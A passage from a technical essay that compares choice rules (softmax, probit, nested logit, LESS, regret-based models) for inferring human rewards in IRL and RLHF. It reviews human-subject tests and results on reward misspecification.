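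### The normal curve for long menus

With many options, the softmax probability of a choice is a ratio of exponentials. Under probit, it is the probability that the chosen option's noisy value exceeds all the others. In general, computing this requires an integral with one dimension fewer than the number of options. Train (1995), in *Simulation Methods for Probit and Related Models Based on Convenient Error Partitioning*, explains that this integral has no closed form and must be approximated numerically.

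Baker and colleagues' maze allowed nine moves, so the general integral would have had eight dimensions. Evaluating it on a grid with ten points per dimension would take 100 million evaluations, while the softmax needs nine exponentials. An analyst can instead draw random noise many times and count how often each option has the highest value. Estimating a probability of 0.24 with a standard error of 1% of its value takes about 32,000 draws, and the analyst has to repeat this for every observation at every step of the search. Counting also gives the search no useful gradient, because a small change in the values usually leaves the highest option in every draw unchanged. Economists developed smoother simulators to avoid this problem.

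The economic literature directly supports the computational explanation. Hajivassiliou and Ruud (1993), in *Classical Estimation Methods for LDV Models Using Simulation*, recall that the need to calculate high-dimensional integrals repeatedly had restricted researchers to special classes of models. Connors, Hess and Daly still describe the amount of computation needed to find the probabilities as the key constraint on using probit. Train (2010), in *Logit*, calls logit "by far the easiest and most widely used" model of discrete choice, and attributes its popularity to a closed formula that is easy to interpret.

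But a high-dimensional integral is the price of correlated noise, which the softmax doesn't offer at all. If the noise is independent and equally spread for every option, probit needs only a one-dimensional integral, however long the menu:

P(c) = integral over z of φ(z) × [product over all other options k of Φ(z + v(c) − v(k))]

Here each option's own noise has s = 1. A computer can approximate this with a few dozen values of z, which would have been feasible for nine moves even in 2005.

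Correlated noise lets probit handle the red bus/blue bus problem, in which two of the options are buses that differ only in color. Suppose driving and both buses have the same average value, and the noise in the two buses' values has a correlation of 0.9. Probit then gives driving 45% of the trips, near the sensible answer of a half, while the softmax gives it a third.

The computational argument for the softmax is strongest when the choice is among whole routes. Even the simple version of probit then takes too much computation, because its product has a term for every other route. Ziebart and colleagues' backward pass relies on the exponential of a sum being a product of exponentials, and the normal curve has no such property.

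McFadden's nested logit model can also allow for similar options, and it takes little computation. The analyst sorts the options into groups, and the person chooses a group by one softmax and an option within it by another. Pitis suggests it for menus with many near-duplicates. In the example of ten paraphrases and one distinct reply, setting β to 10 within the groups and 1 between them lowers the paraphrases' share from 91% to 56%. Every probability still has a closed form, although the log-likelihood is no longer concave in general. Pitis knows of no work applying nested logit to RLHF. The amount of computation can't be the reason, but someone does have to decide which replies are similar.

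The table compares the rules, with d as the gap in favour of the chosen option and β and s set to 1.

| Rule | Probability with two options | Likelihood with two options | Likelihood with many options | Useful gradients | Convex loss for linear rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) | Closed form | Closed form, a ratio of exponentials | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect choice | 1 if d > 0, 0 if d < 0 | Closed form | Closed form | No | Yes, but infinite after a mistake |
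| ε-greedy | 1 − ε/2 if d > 0, ε/2 if d < 0 | Closed form | Closed form | No | No |
| Probit, independent noise | Φ(d) | One standard function | One-dimensional integral | Yes | Yes |
| Probit, correlated noise | Φ(d) | One standard function | Integral with K − 1 dimensions | Yes, at a high cost | Yes, if the correlations are fixed |
| Hinge | None, only the loss max(0, 1 − d) | None | None, but the loss needs only the best alternative | Yes, up to the margin | Yes |

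### Leaving the curve open

A learner doesn't have to assume any particular one of these curves. Theorists often assume only that the link function is increasing and symmetric between the two options. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) allows any increasing link whose slope stays between two positive limits, including the logistic. The lower limit matters because it is hard to infer the size of a reward gap from choices where the curve is nearly flat. If total rewards can differ by up to 10, the smallest slope is about 1/22,000 for the logistic curve and 1/139,000,000 for the matching normal curve. A straight line over the same range has a slope of 1/20, so by this measure it is much more convenient than the logistic curve.

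*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trains an agent without knowing the link function. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the agent's network and uses comparisons to determine which version behaves better. It then moves the network in the direction of the change if the new version wins most comparisons and in the opposite direction if it loses, so it needs only the sign of the difference in value.

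They tested this on two simulated robots, using artificial preferences that followed either a logistic or a linear curve. The first three methods in the table assume a logistic curve. The numbers are average returns over 50 runs, so higher is better.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
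| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG, which inverts the logistic curve | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG lost 388 and 248 points when its assumption of a logistic curve became false, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 each time. Zhang and Ying conclude that the wrong link function can materially reduce performance. Some of the loss may have another cause, because the evolution strategy, which keeps whichever version wins and assumes no curve, lost 415 points on Hopper. The linear preferences may have been less informative there. ZPG also remained far ahead of the other methods that assume a logistic curve. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still gets the direction of each step right and errs only in the length.

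Because the method ignores the size of the difference, it needs new comparisons after every update, and the bound on its error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The robots' networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, while a language model can have billions of parameters.

Kallus keeps a fixed set of comparisons and fits the language model together with the curve that relates the reward gap between two answers to how often people prefer one over the other. This is possible because the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. If people prefer A to B as often as they prefer B to C, those two gaps are equal whatever the curve's shape, so the gap from A to C is twice as large. How often people prefer A to C then gives the curve's height at twice the original gap. This works only with at least three possible answers and sufficiently varied data.

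One version of the method alternates between the curve and the model:

1. Calculate the gap that the current model implies for each labelled pair, as in DPO.
2. Sort the pairs by gap and find the increasing curve that best fits the labels.
3. Hold the curve fixed, improve the model by gradient steps, and start again.

The best-fitting curve in step 2 is a staircase, which is flat almost everywhere, so the gradients disappear as they do under ε-greedy. To train a small Qwen3 language model, Kallus smoothed the staircase, mixed in 5% of a logistic curve and refitted it every 50 steps. A second version estimates the curve by averaging the labels of pairs with similar gaps, and for Qwen3 it also needed 5% of a logistic curve. Its loss is the same for a reward and its negative, so the program has to check the sign after training. A third version ranks pairs against other pairs. Its exact objective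 is a step function, which Kallus replaced with the logistic loss.

A simulation compared the three versions with DPO on preferences generated from a logistic curve whose middle was gradually flattened. At the most extreme setting, the simulated people preferred the better option only 56% of the time at a gap of 1 but 94% at a gap of 2. All the methods did well on the logistic curve, but DPO and the ranking version deteriorated as it flattened. The averaging version did best throughout. In the Qwen3 test, where another model's scores served as the true reward, DPO again deteriorated, but the averaging and staircase versions were noisy and the ranking version was the most stable. That test had only four repetitions and no human labels.

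In theory, the averaging version loses almost nothing by not knowing the curve, provided the curve is smooth enough. The ranking version can need much more data. For one class of flexible models, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data with averaging and 4,096 times as much with ranking. The main obstacle to leaving the curve unknown is therefore that optimization becomes difficult, a problem that a fixed logistic curve avoids.

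### A formula engineers already had

Engineers' familiarity with the softmax may explain the part of the Boltzmann rule's popularity that differences in computation do not. A neural network that sorts images into ten categories usually ends in a softmax over ten scores, and engineers train it with the cross-entropy loss. A language model predicts its next token in the same way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* explains that fitting a reward model amounts to training such a classifier, with the rewards of the two answers as its scores. Ziegler and colleagues' loss for four answers is likewise the standard loss for a classifier with four categories. Engineers could therefore build a reward model from functions that deep-learning libraries already had.

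In 1973, the statistician Springall had already defined the values in the Bradley–Terry model as weighted sums of measured features, which turns the model into an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features. Probit regression was also a standard tool in statistics, but it never became a standard output layer for neural networks.

The researchers of 2005 to 2007 would already have known the softmax formula from reinforcement learning, where it was used to choose a machine's actions. Neu and Szepesvári introduce it as a "Boltzmann action-selection" policy. Borrowing a known policy would explain why researchers chose softmax in small mazes, where random slips would have been just as easy to compute.

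The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Kallus comes close to stating it when explaining the stability of the ranking version, which keeps "a familiar logistic surrogate that is easy to optimize". But he gives two reasons there, familiarity and ease of optimization, and they are hard to separate. The softmax became the standard output layer partly because it is easy to differentiate, so even engineers who chose it out of habit benefited from a choice others had made partly for computational reasons.

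## Tests of the rule on people whose goals are known

Engineers may have used the softmax rule because it was easy and familiar, but that doesn't show that it describes how people choose. To test whether it does, a researcher has to know how much the person choosing values each option.

Suppose someone chooses many times between two payments that differ by $1, and between two others that differ by $2. They take the larger payment 70% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. If each extra dollar is worth the same to them, the first result implies that β is 0.85 per dollar, and the softmax rule then wrongly predicts 84% for the second. If the options were paintings, whose values to the person are unknown, a learner could fit both results perfectly by inferring that the second difference in value was 1.3 times the first.

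The taxi study and the calibration tests on language-model comparisons both had this weakness, because the researchers learned the values from people's choices. If researchers know the reward in advance, they only have to fit β.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan doubt that anyone can know a real person's reward. An experimenter who asked people to report their rewards would have to make an assumption about how biases affect the reports, and would not notice if it was wrong. The three researchers simulated people instead. Others gave real people a goal, for example by teaching them how a game awards points. Such tests assume that people adopt the goal and want nothing else. The main tests of this kind date from 2020 and 2022, more than a decade after psychologists and IRL researchers adopted the rule.

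### One path on the left and three on the right

In *LESS is More* (2020), Bobu, Scobee and colleagues tested the version of the rule that Ziebart and colleagues had applied to whole routes in 2008. They expected it to fail as it does with the red and blue buses, because someone moving through a room or guiding a robot arm can choose from a continuum of similar paths.

In their online study, people chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. They were told to pick a short path that avoided the obstacle. One group saw a path around the left side and its mirror image around the right. A second group saw these two paths and two more on the right that were just as short and had the same number of turns. As an attention check, both groups also saw a longer path that went through the obstacle.

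People might still have preferred one side for their own reasons, so the researchers measured this preference in the first group, where 47.5% chose the left path. That makes the odds of left against a single right-hand path about 0.90 to 1. Under the softmax rule, those odds stay the same when more paths are added, whatever people's reasons were. Left should therefore get 0.90/(0.90 + 3), or 23%, of the choices in the second group, which had three right-hand paths, but 41% of that group chose it.

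The researchers' alternative, LESS, reduces the weight of a path that has many similar neighbours:

P(path) is proportional to exp(reward of the path) / [sum of its similarities to all paths, including itself]

Similarity is highest for paths with identical features and falls towards 0 as the features diverge. If the maximum is 1 and the three right-hand paths count as identical, LESS divides each one's weight by 3, so together they weigh as much as one path. It then predicts that the probability of choosing left stays at 47.5%. If each pair of right-hand paths had a similarity of 0.5, the divisor would be 2 and the probability of choosing left would be 38%.

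The observed share differed significantly from the softmax prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The test overstates the evidence against softmax because it treats the 47.5% as exact, although that figure came from only 40 people. The second group had only 37. When chance variation in both groups is included, the softmax prediction is off by about 1.8 standard errors (p ≈ 0.08). Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the right-hand paths over the other two. Still, the softmax error is in the direction that Debreu's 1960 objection would predict.

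The study counts against only some uses of the softmax. If the three right-hand paths begin with the same step, the per-action rule of 2007 predicts that people will take the left path about half the time. Ziebart and colleagues had treated this behaviour as a defect, which they called label bias, but here it would have improved the prediction.

Ignoring similarity also distorts what a learner infers. For example, a robot might consider two hypotheses, that a person values the left side 1 more than the right, or the right side 1 more than the left. With one path on the left, three on the right and β = 1, under the softmax rule a choice of the left path multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 4.4, but a choice of a right-hand path multiplies the odds of the second by only 1.7. Under LESS, the factor is 2.7 in both cases.

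Bobu and colleagues also had twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. They had no true reward to check the results against, so they measured whether the robot's inferences stayed the same when a computer sampled different sets of alternative paths. This measures consistency but not accuracy, since a rule can give the same wrong answer every time. When people tried to keep the mug away from a laptop, inferences from a single demonstration were more consistent under LESS than under the softmax if the computer sampled 100 paths or fewer. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the softmax was more consistent.

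LESS requires the similarity of every pair of paths. For 1,000 sampled paths, that means about half a million calculations, which a computer can do quickly. Deciding which features make two paths similar is harder, as it is with nested logit.

### Habits in a kitchen

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan tested the assumption that a person's errors are independent from one moment to the next. Ramachandran and Amir used this assumption in 2007 to multiply the probabilities of separate actions, and the causal-entropy model of 2010 also includes it.

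The softmax rule assumes that past choices don't affect the next one once the reward is known. This assumption fails for a commuter with a habit. Suppose route B's reward is 1 higher than route A's. At β = 1, the rule gives A a probability of 0.27 each morning, even after the commuter has taken A four mornings in a row.

Laidlaw and Dragan kept the exponential but applied it to whole policies:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

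A learner starts with these probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes the person. In a simplified version, the commuter has one of two habits: taking route A on 95% of mornings or taking route B on 95% of mornings. The A habit starts with a probability of 0.27 and the B habit with 0.73. After one morning on route A, the probability of the A habit is 0.87, and the predicted chance of seeing A again is 0.84. After four mornings in a row on route A, that chance is 0.95.

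The test used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan took the game's reward as the players' goal. At every step, each model predicted a player's next action from six possibilities. In all three kitchens, the softmax rule predicted no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate people from many recordings. The policy distribution needed only the player's earlier actions in the same game, which lasted about three minutes.

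The recordings include examples of the habits that explain why the two models performed differently. In each kitchen, a player returned to the same position several times and made the same inefficient move. The softmax rule kept predicting a different move, while the policy distribution began to predict the player's actual move.

The comparison with random guessing understates how well the softmax rule can predict. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players. They had found that simulated cooks scored almost nothing with a lower β. The rule is the same as random guessing at β = 0, so the best-fitting β would predict at least as well as random guessing on the data used to fit it. Most of the recorded actions were also "stay" (the player did nothing). With those removed, the softmax rule predicted better, though still worse than the other two models.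 A better β could lower the probability the rule assigns to wrong moves, but it would not make the rule adapt to a player's habits.

The more accurate model was also much harder to compute. The researchers approximated the distribution with a network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy, and trained a second network to help keep the policies varied. This training was prone to instability. They then sampled 50,000 policies and trained another network on the resulting games to predict the next action. In 2007, researchers who wanted a likelihood they could compute quickly could not have used such a model.

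### What people compare in two clips

The corresponding test for RLHF came five years after Christiano and colleagues had applied the rule to video clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, kept the logistic curve but replaced the summed reward of each clip with its regret:

regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given state onwards. This version of the formula applies when actions have certain outcomes.

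Suppose a delivery van is five squares from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other it takes two steps away. The summed reward is −2 in both, so the 2017 rule gives each clip a probability of one half of being preferred. But the van ends the first clip three steps from the destination and the second clip seven steps from it. The best possible total from the start is −5. The van can still achieve that after the first clip, so the regret is 0. After the second clip, the best total it can achieve is −2 − 7 = −9, so the regret is 4. If people choose by a softmax over negative regret with β = 1, they prefer the first clip with a probability of 0.98.

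Summed reward and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. One clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall but end before it hits, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the car has lost nothing yet, but the second has lower regret because the car was driven well in a bad situation.

To find out which quantity people use, the researchers taught participants to drive a van around a grid for money. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most steps cost a dollar or two. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The final dataset had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The researchers fitted the scale of the reward, and therefore β, separately for each model, and the table gives each model's average loss on held-out answers.

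| Model | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Softmax over summed reward | 0.62 |
| Softmax over regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.62 means that the model typically gave people's answers a probability of 54%, and a loss of 0.57 means 57%. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could answer "same", and a model that doesn't allow for ties has a loss of at least 0.69 on every such answer.

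Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. No function of summed reward alone can produce this pattern, so a normal curve or a lapse rate would not have fixed the 2017 model.

Knox and colleagues removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This was reasonable if those people had misunderstood the task, but it may also have removed errors that any model of near-rational choice would struggle to explain. The researchers favoured the summed-reward model by collecting a second batch of comparisons solely to help it learn, because without them it produced worse driving than random moves.

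Both models produced near-optimal driving when given about 180 comparisons or more. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the summed-reward model. The summed-reward model also has a problem that more comparisons cannot solve. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, but it changes a reward of −1 per step to +1, which makes never arriving the best plan.

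Learning a reward from regret requires the repeated planning that Christiano and colleagues had avoided, because V depends on the reward. Knox and colleagues used an approximation based on policies computed in advance. A later method, contrastive preference learning, avoids the problem by learning a policy directly. A test on people had already favoured regret, but according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler to learn with and so much research builds on it.

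The choice between the two models matters less for chatbots. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that they give the same probabilities if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions, unless the labeller is thinking about how the conversation will continue. The evidence for regret therefore counts against the model used for robots and Atari games, but not much against reward models for single answers.

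When the conditions fail, a learner that assumes people judge by summed reward will misinterpret those who judge by regret. It will mistake an action's optimal advantage (how far the action falls short of the best one) for its reward. In the van example, it would assign a reward of 0 to a step towards the destination and −2 to a step away, although the true reward for each is −1.

The main comparison uses the logistic curve for both models, so it can't show whether another curve would fit better. The dataset is public and the reward is known, so it is well suited to testing the normal curve or a lapse rate.

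### What labellers expect to happen next

Under the regret model, people judge a clip as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace this perfect agent with the one the labeller expects. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good choice only if the car never swerves. Two labellers with the same values may disagree about a clip of that choice if one expects the car to swerve and the other doesn't.

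Eight years after the 2017 experiments, the researchers tested whether expectations affect preferences. Before comparing clips from a driving simulator, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Each participant then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

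The analysis covered 46 people per group out of 259 recruited, and used only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. The study supports the claim that expectations influence comparisons, but it can't measure how well any choice rule fits, because the researchers did not know how each participant valued speed and safety.

In a simulation with known rewards, an agent that sometimes moved at random did not always do better when the simulated labeller knew about the random moves. When half the moves were random, the agent's average return was −7.4 if the labeller knew about them and −8.5 if the labeller assumed the agent had perfect control. When only 10% were random, the average return was higher if the labeller assumed perfect control, at 3.1 compared with 1.5.

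If a short video can change people's answers, engineers could also try to train people to answer as the model predicts, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes. A good fit after such training would show that people can follow the rule when encouraged to, but it would not justify assuming that earlier labellers had followed it.

### Treating a bias as noise

Chan and colleagues tested whether a choice rule that fits badly can still be good enough for inferring rewards. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. A simulated robot then tried to infer each person's reward from their behaviour, with 64 possible rewards in one set of tests. When the robot assumed softmax choice with β = 10, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its beliefs before it had observed any behaviour.

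The smoker who accepts ten cigarettes shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner starts by giving equal probability to the true hypothesis and the false one. Its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth, is 0.69. After ten cigarettes, with β = 1, the odds are 22,000 to 1 against the truth and the loss is 10.

In many cases the robot did better if it knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. A robot that modelled short-sighted people as discounting the future too steeply, when they planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, still beat one that assumed softmax choice. However, all these people were simulated, each with a single bias that the researchers had specified. Real people have a mixture of biases, some of which nobody has described.

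*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) is more favourable to the softmax rule, provided that the learner fits β. It studies demonstrations, comparisons and stops, which Jeon and colleagues had modelled with the rule two years earlier. First, a person gives feedback for a reward the researchers have specified, and the learner finds the β that best explains that feedback. The learner then uses this β to infer an unknown reward.

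In simulations, fitting β instead of setting it to 1 helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with optimists. At some levels of optimism, none of the rewards the researchers tried made softmax behaviour resemble the person's. Even where fitting helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better.

In one user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards in a grid. To infer each reward, the learner used a β fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult, and with them the fitted β led to better inferences than β = 1. The comparisons were easy and people made few mistakes, so fitting β made little difference. The benefit of fitting was especially large when the learner could choose which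 kind of feedback to request.

These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, whose robot used a fixed β of 10. A low β limits the damage a bias can do. With β = 0.1, the smoker's ten cigarettes favour the false hypothesis by a factor of only 2.7, instead of 22,000. If the smoker had also chosen the worse option every time during calibration, the best-fitting non-negative β would be 0, and the learner would keep its initial beliefs. Consistent with this, Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. But their user study only compared softmax rules with different values of β, so it shows that fitting β is worthwhile, but not whether a different rule would have worked better for the same seven people.

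They also found that the best kind of feedback depends on β. Jeon and colleagues had found demonstrations most useful early on, but their experiments treated answers as free of mistakes. When β is low, someone giving a demonstration chooses almost at random from many paths, many of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison can offer two paths whose difference is informative, so it can teach the learner more even if the person is just as error-prone.

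### Errors that do no harm

In the theory of misspecified inverse reinforcement learning, an error in the choice rule is harmless to a learner that only needs to find the best behaviour if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This is Skalse and Abate's condition, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that it covers all the harmless errors in the per-action softmax. The Overcooked players who kept repeating an inefficient move violated the condition in those positions. People who follow the causal-entropy model can violate it too. In the example of the direct road and the fork, if the direct road is better by 0.1 than either route through the fork, the causal-entropy driver still heads for the fork 64% of the time, because two routes continue from it.

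Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the choice rule can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues had bounded the error in the reward by the error in the choice probabilities. The two results are compatible because the two groups measure reward error differently. Suppose a person's values would lead a softmax chooser with β = 1 to pick tea over coffee 51% of the time, but the person actually picks tea 49% of the time. The true reward gap is 0.04 in favour of tea, and the inferred gap is 0.04 in favour of coffee. This error is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared difference between rewards. Skalse and Abate first rescale both rewards to the same size, which makes the error as large as it can be, because the learner has the order backwards.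 Their measure is the right one for a system that will pursue the inferred reward as far as it can, but Hong and colleagues' measure is a better guide to the harm when a robot makes one drink for someone with almost no preference.
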